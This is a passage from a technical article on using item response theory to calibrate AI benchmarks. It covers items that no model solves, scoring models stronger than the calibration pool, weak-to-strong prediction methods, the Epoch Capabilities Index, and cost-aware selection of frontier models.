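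A strong respondent provides much better evidence about a suspect item than a weak one does. If the example item is sound, there is a 53% chance that all 40 models in the invented pool fail it, and if it is broken, they are certain to. Their 40 failures therefore raise the odds that the item is broken by a factor of only 1.9. Five models at θ = 3 would each have an even chance of solving the sound item. If all five failed, and their failures were independent, the odds would rise by a factor of 32. That factor assumes the item's difficulty is 3. At a difficulty of 6, all five would fail even a sound item 95% of the time, so someone still has to inspect it.

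If the pool includes both weak and strong models, the pattern of their answers can also help identify mislabelled items. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item, one in which accuracy rises towards 100% with ability and one in which it falls towards zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models give the reference answer less often, which suggests that it is wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 items with the strongest such evidence to be mislabelled, after reading other models' arguments for and against the reference answer. The method cannot assess zero-solve items, whose accuracy neither rises nor falls with ability, so Land and Bikel inspected those by hand.

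Land and Bikel's method also needs enough models. Precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, even though the smaller sets covered the same range of ability. They add that the method works less well when few of the models are strong.

Even strong models can agree on a wrong answer. The method flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, whose answers two independent experts had confirmed. Weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. It is impossible to tell this pattern from an error in the answer key using only the models' answers.

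A correct answer from a strong model is not conclusive either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning identified the software release that had introduced that parameter.

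Strong models can also help review items. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and examined failed attempts before people made the final judgement. OpenAI notes that better models have made faulty items easier to find. An engineer can check a strong model's failed attempt to see whether the test rejected correct work.

### Falling back on a prediction

An unsolved item that passes inspection still needs a difficulty estimate before an adaptive test can use it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test, a language exam with tens of thousands of items, calibrates items that have too little data. A regression on each item's features predicts its parameters, and this prediction sets the item's prior. The answers then adjust the prediction, and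 estimates for items with few answers stay close to it.

The exam's developers calibrate each quarter separately and then combine the results. Each quarter's estimate already includes a prior, so simply multiplying four of them together would count the prior four times. The procedure subtracts the four priors and adds one back. In terms of precision, the inverse of the variance, the calculation for a single parameter is:

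combined precision = sum of the quarterly precisions − sum of the quarterly priors' precisions + precision of one new prior

The combined precision is large and positive for an item with plenty of data. When the data barely identify an item, its quarterly estimates are hardly more precise than their priors, and noise can make the combined precision negative. If the quarterly precisions added up to 11, the four priors' precisions to 16, and the new prior had a precision of 4, the combined precision would be 11 − 16 + 4 = −1, which is impossible. The procedure flags such items and gives them the parameters that the regression predicts for an item with those features, with the uncertainty of that prediction. Jewsbury and colleagues treat the share of flagged items as a sign of whether the quarterly data are informative enough.

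For items with usable estimates, the combined locations correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to a year of data. The margins of error were somewhat too small, by about 9% for the locations of items with the fewest answers. Both calibrations used feature-based priors, so their agreement does not show how accurate the predictions are for items that depend entirely on those priors.

A benchmark could treat its zero-solve items the same way, but they lack information for a different reason. Duolingo's flagged items tend to lack answers, whereas a zero-solve item may have thousands, all wrong. Replacing its estimate with the prediction alone would discard the lower limit that those failures place on its difficulty, and could put the item at a difficulty where half the pool should have solved it.

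Keeping the failures and using the prediction as the prior would avoid this. Suppose the features of two unsolved items predict difficulties of 1 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a fixed at 1, the 40 failures in the invented pool would raise the most probable values to about 3.0 and 4.5. The resulting order comes entirely from the items' features. A regression fitted to items the pool could solve would have to extrapolate to these harder ones, so the order is only as reliable as the features' ability to predict difficulty beyond the pool's range.

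## Scoring a model stronger than every calibrating model

Once every item has a difficulty, whether estimated from the pool's answers or predicted, evaluators can score new models. Scores for a model stronger than the whole pool are unreliable because the well-calibrated items are too easy for it, and the hard items may have badly wrong parameters that the evaluator treats as exact.

### Good items that are too easy

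Suppose a test has 100 items, 25 each at difficulties of −2, −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Suppose also that the recorded parameters are exactly right.

| Ability of the new model | Expected score | Standard error of the ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 76.6% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.20 |

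A model at θ = 4 has 2.7 times the odds of solving any given item as a model at θ = 3, but its expected score is only three answers higher. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 answers due to chance, so the weaker model would score at least as high as the stronger one about one time in six.

Adding more items of the same kind improves precision slowly. Matching the precision for a model at θ = 0 would take about 430 items for a model at θ = 3 and 1,040 for one at θ = 4. A hundred items with a difficulty of 4 would measure the model at θ = 4 more precisely than those 1,040, with a standard error of 0.20.

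Near the top of the scale, a single answer also changes the ability estimate substantially. A score of 97 corresponds to an ability of θ = 3.5, 98 to 3.9 and 99 to 4.6. A perfect score has no finite estimate, for the same reason that an item no calibrating model solved has no finite difficulty. A model at θ = 4 would get a perfect score 15% of the time, and one at θ = 5 about half the time.

Faulty items therefore distort the estimates for strong models more. If one of the 100 items had a wrong answer key, so that every correct answer to it counted as a failure, the estimate would drop by about 0.45 for a model at θ = 4 but by only 0.03 for a model at θ = 0.

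Some researchers are looking for information in easy items beyond whether the answer is right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of how models solve easy items reveal how capable they are on harder ones. It measures that capability with an IRT score, so it still needs harder items with sound parameters. Its experiments with reasoning models mainly use open-weight ones, because developers of closed models do not consistently release the reasoning.

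### Hard items with the wrong difficulty

Adding 25 items with a true difficulty of 3, again with a discrimination of 1, lowers the standard error for a model at θ = 4 from 0.75 to 0.39 if the new items' recorded difficulties are correct. The new items then supply 73% of the information about that model.

Suppose instead that a prior has pulled the recorded difficulty of all 25 items down to 2. The model at θ = 4 still gets about 116 of the 125 items right, but that score now gives an ability estimate of 3.35, with a reported standard error of 0.37. The typical total error, which combines bias and chance variation, is about 0.74, almost the same as with the 100 easy items alone, even though the reported standard error has halved.

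A small error in the difficulty of some items shifts a model's score by roughly the error times the share of information those items supply. That share is 73% for the model at θ = 4 and 6% for a model at θ = 0, so a validation study on models like those in the pool would hardly reveal the error.

The errors matter so much in this example because all 25 items share the same error. If each recorded difficulty were off by about 1 in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel, and the true standard error would be only a little above 0.4. But errors in the difficulties of hard items often have a common cause, such as a prior, a wrong guessing floor or one unusual model in the pool that solved several of them.

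Shared errors do not always change a ranking. When all slopes are equal and every model answers the same items, the model with more correct answers gets the higher ability estimate, whatever the item difficulties. Wrong difficulties can reorder models that answered different items, as in adaptive testing, and wrong slopes can reorder models even when they answered the same items.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

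Researchers can measure some of this damage by leaving the strongest models out of a calibration and then predicting their scores. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, did this with 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method used the "source" models' answers to every item, and a "target" model's answers to only 50 items, to predict the target model's accuracy on the full benchmark. The estimation gap is the average absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

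In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked 75% of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. In the other, the weakest half were the sources and the top 30% were the targets. They repeated each version 100 times. Five of the methods are especially relevant here:

- Random sampling reports the average score on 50 randomly chosen items and ignores the source models.
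- Random-Search-Learn fits a regression that predicts a model's full score from its 50 answers. It tries 10,000 random sets of items and keeps the one that works best on held-out source models.
- P-IRT is the frozen-parameter prediction from tinyBenchmarks.
- GP-IRT blends the P-IRT prediction with a weighted average of the target's actual answers.
- AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) starts from the average on a random sample and uses the source models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample.

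| Method | Gap with similar sources and targets, 50 items | Gap with weak sources and strong targets, 50 items | The same with 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random-Search-Learn | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Random-Search-Learn was the best of 11 methods when the source and target models were similar. With weak sources and strong targets, it did worse than random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. Quadrupling the number of items more than halved the error of random sampling, which is mostly due to chance. It hardly reduced the error of Random-Search-Learn, which suggests that this error is mostly bias.

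The weak-to-strong version also had a third fewer source models, so part of the loss could come from a smaller pool. But an experiment on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, suggests that the source models' accuracy range matters separately from their number. When the source models covered all levels of accuracy, a simple regression more than halved the error of random sampling. When they were all below 80% accuracy, the regression still helped for targets within that range but became much worse for targets above it.

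### Why the regressions fail

A regression that predicts total scores sets each item's weight using the source models' results. If no source model solved an item, its column contains only zeros and its weight is exactly zero, so a strong target that solves the item gets no credit for it. Items that few source models solved also tend to get small weights, because these regressions penalise large ones.

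The penalty also pulls predictions towards the average score of the source models. This reduces noise for a target from the same population, but a target stronger than all the sources is always above that average, so the pull tends to make its predicted score too low. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, saw this pattern in their own method, which tended to predict scores that were too low for the best models and too high for the worst. They advise against using its item subsets for models much better or worse than the sources, because these models may pass or fail every item in the subset.

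### Why IRT methods hold up better but do not win

P-IRT is less vulnerable because it chooses the ability at which the expected score on the tested items matches the observed score. If the recorded difficulties of the hard items are too low, the estimated ability is also too low, and the two errors largely cancel in the predicted percentage. In the 125-item example, the ability estimate was off by 0.65, but the model's predicted score on those items would still be about 116.

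Predicting full-benchmark accuracy is therefore an easier test than estimating ability. An estimation gap of 5 points does not show that the θ behind the prediction is close to the true value. An evaluator who publishes abilities, or compares models that took different items, is more exposed to errors in θ than the P-IRT results suggest.

The cancellation works only when the tested items resemble the rest of the benchmark. P-IRT chooses the tested items by clustering the benchmark's items according to how the source models answered them. Items that nearly all the source models failed have similar answer patterns, so the tested set may include only a few items from a large and varied group of hard ones. The prediction for the untested hard items then depends heavily on their recorded parameters.

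A random sample has no such bias, and its error is slightly smaller for a strong model. With 50 items, the typical error is about 5.6 points for a model with a true accuracy of 50% and 4.5 points for one at 80%, because the stronger model's answers vary less. To improve on this, a method has to predict which untested items the strong model is likely to fail, and the weak models' answers contain little information about that.

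Suppose a strong model solves 95% of the 700 items that the source models could handle, and half of the 300 that they nearly always failed. A method that perfectly separated these two groups, and corrected for a sample with too many items from one of them, would reduce the error of a random sample by only 15%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which of the 300 hard items the strong model solves, and the source models' results reveal little about that because they failed nearly all of them.

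GP-IRT has a further weakness. As Bowyer and colleagues describe it, the blend of its two parts depends on an estimate of the IRT model's error:

λ = b² / (b² + σ²/4n)

Here λ is the weight on the average of actual answers, b is the estimated error of the IRT predictions, σ² is the variance of the answers and n is the number of tested items. The method estimates b by fitting the IRT model to half of the source data and checking its predictions on the other half. If all the sources are weak, b measures the error in predicting weak models from other weak models. It will probably be too small for a strong target, and the blend will then give the IRT predictions too much weight.

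### How AIPW uses the weak models

AIPW trains a new regression for each target model, with the 50 tested items as data points. It learns to predict whether the target solves an item from which source models solved it, and applies this to every item in the benchmark. The final estimate is:

estimate = average score on the tested items + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the untested items − average prediction for the tested items)

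where n is the number of tested items and N the number in the benchmark. Suppose a model solves 80% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. If the average prediction is 0.78 for those 50 items and 0.74 for the others, the sample was probably a little too easy. The correction is 0.95 × (−0.04), which lowers the estimate to 76.2%.

If every prediction were 10 points too low, the estimate would be the same, because only the difference between the two averages counts. If the predictions carry no information, the method is about as accurate as plain random sampling. This explains why it still works for stronger models. It beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, and its average advantage was 12.6%, compared with 30.4% when the source and target models were similar.

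The gain depends on how well the predictions correlate with the target's answers. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of that correlation, so an advantage of 30% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, and one of 12.6% to about 0.5. The perfect division into easy and hard items in the last example also has a correlation of about 0.5. AIPW's gain for strong targets is therefore about what one would expect if the weak models' results separated easy items from hard ones but gave little information about the hard ones.

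Randomly sampling more items may work better than using another method with fewer. For strong targets, random sampling with 100 items had a gap of 3.1 points, smaller than that of any method with 50. When sources and targets were alike, Random-Search-Learn had a smaller average gap with 50 items (2.7 points) than random sampling had with 100 (3.3 points). These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that doubling the random sample beats every other method in that case too.

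### The same test with a fixed number of models

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong test on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used results that Zhang's team had processed, so their test checks the methods more than the data. The pool always contained 30 source models, so a smaller pool cannot explain the losses. The targets were again the top 30%, and each method could use 10% of the items. The next table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. This measure counts large errors more heavily than the estimation gap does.

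| Method | Sources from the whole range | Sources from the weakest 50% | Sources from the weakest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.93 | 11.36 | 8.58 |
| gp-IRT | 2.35 | 4.28 | 4.10 |
| Random sampling | 3.54 | 3.82 | 3.84 |
| AIPW | 3.02 | 3.57 | 3.52 |

The new method, mRMR++, selects items that are informative about the total score but do not duplicate one another. It then fits a regression that can use pairs of answers as well as single answers. It was the most accurate method when the sources covered the whole range, but its error grew almost sixfold when they did not. GP-IRT's error rose by about 80%. AIPW had the lowest error in the weak-to-strong tests, though its margin over random sampling was within the uncertainty.

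Rankings also got worse. When the source models came from the weakest half, mRMR++ put 24% of the pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 13% for gp-IRT and 12% for random sampling.

A strong target can differ from the source models in ways besides strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a target and a source model agreed on an item, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies. Most methods made larger errors for targets that agreed less with the sources. This could mean that new kinds of model are hard to predict even when they are no stronger than the sources.

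Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of an unfamiliar model family by leaving out one family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, and predicting its members' scores from the other families. The error of gp-IRT rose only from 2.33 to 2.61, and that of mRMR++ from 1.90 to 1.92. In these data, prediction error increased much more when models were stronger than the source models than when they came from an unfamiliar family. However, all the families tested had open-weight models on the same leaderboard, and a closed reasoning model may differ from them more than they differ from each other.

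### Does a wider training range help?

In *ZipBench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a milder result, with predictions for stronger models nearly as accurate as those for weaker ones. When they built short versions of benchmarks from the weakest 75% of models and tested them on the stronger ones, the average absolute error was 3.2 points for their own method and 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks. When they built them from the strongest 75% and tested them on the weaker ones, the errors were 3.0 and 3.9.

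When Bowyer and colleagues drew the sources from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest 50%, about 30% of the increase in mRMR++'s error disappeared. For gp-IRT, only 9% disappeared, which is within the margin of error. A wider range therefore helps regressions a good deal but probably explains little of the difference for IRT methods.

The two results may not differ much. With source models from the weakest 70%, gp-IRT's average absolute error in the tests by Bowyer's team was 3.4 points, slightly lower than the 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks in the *ZipBench* test. The benchmarks and the numbers of items differ, so the comparison is rough. The *ZipBench* result looks mild partly because the test compares compression methods only with each other, with no random sample as a baseline. In the tests by Bowyer's team, a random sample had an error of 3.1 points.

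Regression methods also failed in the *ZipBench* test. SparseEval-Linear, which was designed for collections of thousands of models, was off by 27.6 points for the stronger models and 17.6 points for the weaker ones, so model strength is not the only cause of its error.

ZipBench avoids the worst errors because its score is a weighted average of the new model's actual answers. It starts with six real models and creates virtual ones by combining their answers. A virtual model solves an item if at least half of the real models in it do. ZipBench then fits an IRT model, groups similar items and tests the new model on one item from each group. It weights each answer by the size of the item's group.

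The virtual models fill gaps between the real ones but do not extend the range. They cannot solve an item that all six real models failed, and the method accepts only virtual models whose overall accuracy falls between those of the weakest and strongest real models. Items that no model solved have identical columns, so they may end up in one large group. A stronger model's score on the whole group would then depend on a single answer.

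In all these tests, the target models were not much stronger than the source models. When the sources were the weakest 70% or 75% of models, the targets began immediately above them. When the sources were the weakest half, only a fifth of the models lay between the two groups. The results are therefore a fair guide to scoring the next model on a leaderboard, but a less reliable one to scoring a frontier model after calibrating on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

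### Refitting whole benchmarks: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) refits all its parameters when new results arrive instead of keeping them frozen. It treats 41 whole benchmarks as items, each with a score between 0 and 1, according to Epoch AI's overview. Because it needs only published totals, closed frontier models can join the pool even when nobody releases their answers to individual questions. Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models and covers small ones less completely, according to a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

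The formula is the two-parameter model, with a capability C for each AI model in place of ability, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all these parameters together and reports a 90% range for each capability. The priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they pull extreme estimates only slightly towards the middle. A new result can revise a benchmark's difficulty, which can slightly shift the ECI values of other models even if their own results have not changed.

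Refitting lets a strong new model help calibrate the hard benchmarks. Suppose all earlier models scored close to zero on a benchmark, so its difficulty is uncertain, and a new model scores 40% on it. If the new model also scores 80% on several well-calibrated benchmarks, those scores determine its capability, and the 40% then shows roughly how difficult the hard benchmark is.

If the new model scores close to 100% on every well-calibrated benchmark, the 40% score is less useful because it determines only the product α(C − D), which must be about −0.4. The model and the benchmark could both lie a little above the old frontier or both far above it, and either case would fit the data almost equally well. Distinguishing these cases requires benchmarks that are hard enough for the new model but not too hard for some of the earlier ones. Without them, the reported range should widen, which is an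 advantage over scoring with frozen parameters.

### Which benchmarks determine the top scores

Refitting does not make an easy benchmark informative about a strong model. Epoch AI notes that near 0% or 100%, a wide range of ECI values corresponds to almost the same benchmark score. It now includes a model in the index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could therefore fail to qualify.

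Epoch AI also assumes that the noise in a benchmark's scores shrinks towards both ends of the scale. Under that assumption, the information a benchmark gives about a model's capability is approximately proportional to α² × score × (1 − score), as in the two-parameter model for single items. If a model scored 98% on 36 benchmarks and 50% on the other five, all with the same slope and noise, the five would supply 64% of the information about its capability. Selectively reporting favourable results on two or three of those five could then noticeably change the model's index score. Epoch AI tries to limit such selection by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

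A benchmark's slope affects how useful it remains for measuring stronger models. WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. With equal noise, ARC-AGI would give about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model at 145.4. For a model at 170, the formula predicts scores of 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, and ARC-AGI would give about a third as much information as WeirdML. A test builder who kept only the steepest benchmarks would therefore lose WeirdML, the more useful of the two for the stronger model.

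*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the loss of precision with a toy model of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. These margins assume constant noise, which according to the post does not hold well at the ends of the curve. If the noise shrinks there as Epoch AI assumes, the margin for the 95% score would be about 1.7. The correct margin depends on what limits scores near the top, because luck on individual questions matters less as a model approaches 100%, but wrong answer keys and grading faults do not become rarer.

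### What Anthropic says about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic describes this problem in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026. The company computes its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It found that most of the benchmarks were below the model's level, which made the model's score more uncertain. Anthropic writes that "the supply of benchmarks at the frontier is still a bottleneck".

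The card also acknowledges that few tests and models connect the internal results to the public ones, so the company's scores cannot be compared with the public index. Its greatest stated uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Anthropic computed error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. The bars show how much a score depends on particular benchmarks, but they probably understate the full uncertainty because any two selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the data produces only half the spread that entirely new samples of the original size would. The refits also can't show how the score would change if there were more benchmarks at the model's level.

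The uncertainty matters because Anthropic uses the index to look for faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes this use. Its fit does not include dates or computing power, so a poorly measured score is not pulled toward an expected trend. Anthropic compared the rate of improvement before and after three possible turning points and found that it had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The company's newest and least precisely measured model was the last point on each of those trend lines.

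## What adding frontier models to the pool gains, and at what cost

Scores for strong models would be more reliable if the calibration pool included equally strong models. Fisher information for the example item (a = 1.5, b = 3) roughly indicates how much each added model would help.

### One strong model or hundreds of weak ones

The table shows the effect of adding models to the invented pool of 40. The added weak models have the same mix of abilities as the original pool, from θ = −2 to 1.

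| Models added | Standard error of b | Standard error of a | Chance that no model solves the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 40 weak models | 2.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 270 weak models | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| One model at θ = 3 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 27% |
| Five models, at θ = 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.9% |

One strong model improves the estimate of an item's difficulty, b, as much as about 270 weak ones. Even a better mix of weak models would need more than 200 to match it. If an evaluator added only the best weak models, at θ = 1, the standard error of b would stay above 2.6 however many were added, because their results would determine the success rate at θ = 1 but leave the slope uncertain.

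The model at θ = 3 has an even chance of solving the item, so its answer carries the most possible information about b and none about a. The standard error of a still falls, because the weak models' answers alone fit a steep curve centered just above the pool and a shallow one centered far above it equally well. Knowing b more precisely helps distinguish these curves, so the weak models' answers then give a better estimate of the slope.

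The strongest available model is not always the best one to add:

| Ability of the one added model | Standard error of b | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Adding a model at θ = 4 improves the item's calibration slightly more than adding one at θ = 3. Its ability is above the item's difficulty, while the weak pool's is below, so its answer also helps estimate the slope. A model at θ = 6 would almost certainly solve the item, so its answer adds little more information than that of a model at θ = 2. But for an item with a difficulty of 6, a model at θ = 3 has only a 1.1% chance of success. Adding frontier models lets the pool calibrate harder items, but some items will usually still be too hard for it.

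These standard errors understate the uncertainty, as they did for the weak pool. With one strong model added, there is a 27% chance that it alone solves the item, in which case any nearly vertical curve between θ = 1 and θ = 3 fits the data perfectly. Maximum likelihood has a finite solution in 13% of calibrations with the weak pool alone, about 30% with one strong model added, and 73% with all five. By the formula, adding only the model at θ = 3 gives 90% of the reduction in the variance of b that adding all five gives, but an evaluator who did so would often have no usable estimate.

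### Uncertain abilities and related models

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the strong model's ability. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it, mostly from items calibrated on the weak pool that are easy for the new model. Overestimating the ability raises the example item's estimated difficulty by about 87% of the error. A standard error of 0.5 in the ability estimate would increase the standard error of b only from 1.25 to 1.32.

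The error matters more across a whole benchmark. If the difficulty estimates for 200 hard items like this one depend on one frontier model's responses, a typical error in its ability estimate shifts all 200 by about 0.44 in the same direction, and this shared error carries over into later scores. With the five strong models and independent errors of 0.5 in their ability estimates, the typical shift would be about 0.21.

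Under the Rasch model there is a way around the unknown ability. Van der Linden and Eggen, in *An Empirical Bayesian Approach to Item Banking*, treat calibration as a series of comparisons between pairs of items. If a respondent solves exactly one of items i and j, the chance that it solved i is

1 / (1 + exp(bᵢ − bⱼ))

A frontier model's answers can place a hard item relative to another item even if the model's ability is unknown, because ability cancels out of the comparison. Only pairs in which the model solves exactly one of the two items help. The cancellation requires items to have equal slopes, which is not the case in many benchmarks.

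Related models add less than independent ones because they tend to have learned the same facts and make the same mistakes. A standard approximation counts n respondents as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between their answers beyond what their abilities explain. Five models at θ = 3 with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.7 independent models, and the standard error of b would be 0.99, compared with 0.59 for five independent models. An evaluator adding two frontier models should therefore usually choose them from different developers.

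### Choosing respondents by information and cost

In psychometrics, Stocking found that the examinees who contribute most to estimating an item's difficulty contribute little to estimating its discrimination. For a fixed sample size, she therefore suggested using examinees with a wide spread of abilities when a test depends on accurate parameters for individual items, as adaptive tests do.

Examinees of the ideal ability may be scarce, so *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* finds intervals of ability from which to draw examinees, given how many are available at each level. This approach suits AI models well, since there may be only a handful near the top.

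The ideal examinees also depend on the item's parameters, which the tester is still trying to estimate. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* handles this by re-estimating the parameters after each small batch of examinees. In its simulations, each batch had ten examinees chosen to estimate discrimination and difficulty and five chosen to estimate the guessing floor. An evaluator could similarly run one frontier model, update the estimates, and then choose the next model.

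Van der Linden and Ren (2015), in *Optimal Bayesian Adaptive Design for Test-Item Calibration*, choose items for each examinee rather than examinees for each item. During an adaptive test, their method picks the uncalibrated items that the examinee is best suited to calibrate, accounting for uncertainty about both the examinee's ability and the items' parameters. A referee report on the manuscript, *PMET-604*, notes the practical advantage that the method always finds an item to give, whereas a search for the ideal examinee may find nobody. Evaluators could do the same with each new frontier model by adding some poorly calibrated hard items to the tests they already run on it.

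These methods mostly treat all examinees as equally expensive. AI models differ widely in price, so an evaluator needs to compare information per dollar. At the prices given earlier, one row of answers from GPT-6 Astra costs as much as 125 rows from Gemma. If Astra were at θ = 3 and the weak models cost as much as Gemma, the 270 weak rows would cost about twice as much as the one Astra row that provides the same information on the example item. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and the same slope, the Astra row would provide only a fourteenth as much information as an average weak row, and about 1/1,700 as much per dollar.

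Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, apply this kind of reasoning to choosing AI models. Their aim is to estimate how high a benchmark score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores and ask which models to test when the budget doesn't cover them all. They measure a model's cost by its parameter count and rate each set of models by

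− (average variance of the fitted curve) + λ · Σ log(n + ε)

The sum runs over ranges of compute, n is the number of chosen models in each range, ε is a small constant, and λ is the weight given to covering every range. The procedure starts with up to four models, two at the extremes of compute and two near the middle of the curve. It then keeps adding the model with the largest gain per parameter until the budget runs out. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that about 20% of the full budget gives nearly the same curve as testing every model, and that 5% is enough on two of the six benchmarks.

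*A balanced I-optimal sampling design recovers near-full-data capability frontiers* reanalyzed their data and confirmed that the error falls quickly up to about 20% of the budget. It also compared the designed selection with spending the same budget on randomly chosen models. At 20%, the average distance from the full-data curve was 2.15 accuracy points for the designed selection and 1.83 for the random one. Random selection also did better at 5%, 10% and 50% of the budget, although the comparison used only three random draws per setting.

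This doesn't mean random selection would work for hard items. Zhang and Jin's team wanted a curve across the whole range of compute, so results from small models were directly useful, but such results provide almost no information about a hard item's parameters. Parameter count is also a poor measure of a frontier model's cost, because developers of closed models rarely publish it and the cost of running a reasoning model depends heavily on how much text it generates.

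Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, measure cost in tokens instead. Their dataset, WILD, contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. An average item from one table-reasoning task cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. They choose items for a new model by dividing each item's expected information by its average token use. With this method, predicting scores on unseen tasks to within 7 percentage points took 22,000 tokens, down from 141,000. Choosing the items that use the fewest tokens did not work well.

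The WILD rule selects items for measuring a model and would work poorly for calibrating hard items. For a model at θ = 3, the example item is 5.5 times as informative as an equally steep item with a difficulty of 1. If answering the example item took more than 5.5 times as many tokens, the rule would select the easier item. That is sensible for measuring the model, because one item can stand in for another, but calibrating a hard item requires answers to that item. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, partly because of cost, so their savings come mostly from data without the most expensive respondents.

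### Giving frontier models only the hard items

Since a frontier model adds little information about easy items, an evaluator can skip most of them and test the model on all the hard items, plus some well-calibrated items that the weak models have also answered. The evaluator uses the shared items to place the model's ability on the pool's scale, then estimates the hard items' difficulties on the same scale.

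Human testing has used such incomplete designs for decades. Berger's *On the efficiency of IRT models when applied to different sampling designs* discusses two-stage tests that match item difficulty to examinees' abilities, which gives the tester some control over the variance of the estimates.

Habba and colleagues link successive AI benchmark datasets through shared items. They keep 100 items from each earlier dataset as anchors with fixed parameters and calibrate every new dataset against them. On two collections with about 400 models each, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On MMLU, 25 reference models were enough for reliable results, but on the Open LLM Leaderboard errors were unstable with 25 and about 100 were needed. Choosing anchors from across the range of difficulty and discrimination worked much better than taking the items with the highest discrimination.

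The shared items used to place a frontier model should include the hardest ones that the weak pool can calibrate well. With the earlier 100-item test, which has 25 items each at difficulties of −2, −1, 0 and 1, the standard error for a model at θ = 3 is 0.48. If all 100 items had a difficulty of 1, it would be 0.31.

The saving is smaller than the number of skipped items suggests, because the hard items that remain use more tokens. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of them hard, and each hard item uses four times as many tokens as an ordinary one. Running a frontier model on only the hard items and 100 ordinary shared ones skips 70% of the items but saves only 44% of the tokens.

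Skipping items causes no bias if the decision to skip them depends only on answers that remain in the calibration data. An evaluator can therefore use the weak models' failures to decide which items are hard, as long as those failures stay in the data. Fitting the hard items to the frontier models' answers alone would discard the answers used to select them. Some items would be in the set only because the weak models were unlucky on them, and the fit could not correct for that.

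Skipping items causes bias if the choice of which to skip depends on how the frontier model would have done on them. For example, stopping long attempts to save money and treating them as skipped would make the hard items look too easy. Recording skipped easy items as correct is also a mistake, because strong models fail some easy items through careless errors, refusals or wrong answer keys. Assuming hundreds of successes would therefore push the model's estimated ability too high.

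Even a sound design loses some useful checks if it skips easy items for frontier models. A frontier model's failure on an easy item can reveal a wrong answer key, and repeated failures can show that the item's curve levels off below 100%. Giving the model a small random sample of the easy items would keep some of this information while adding few evaluations.

### Several reasoning budgets of one model

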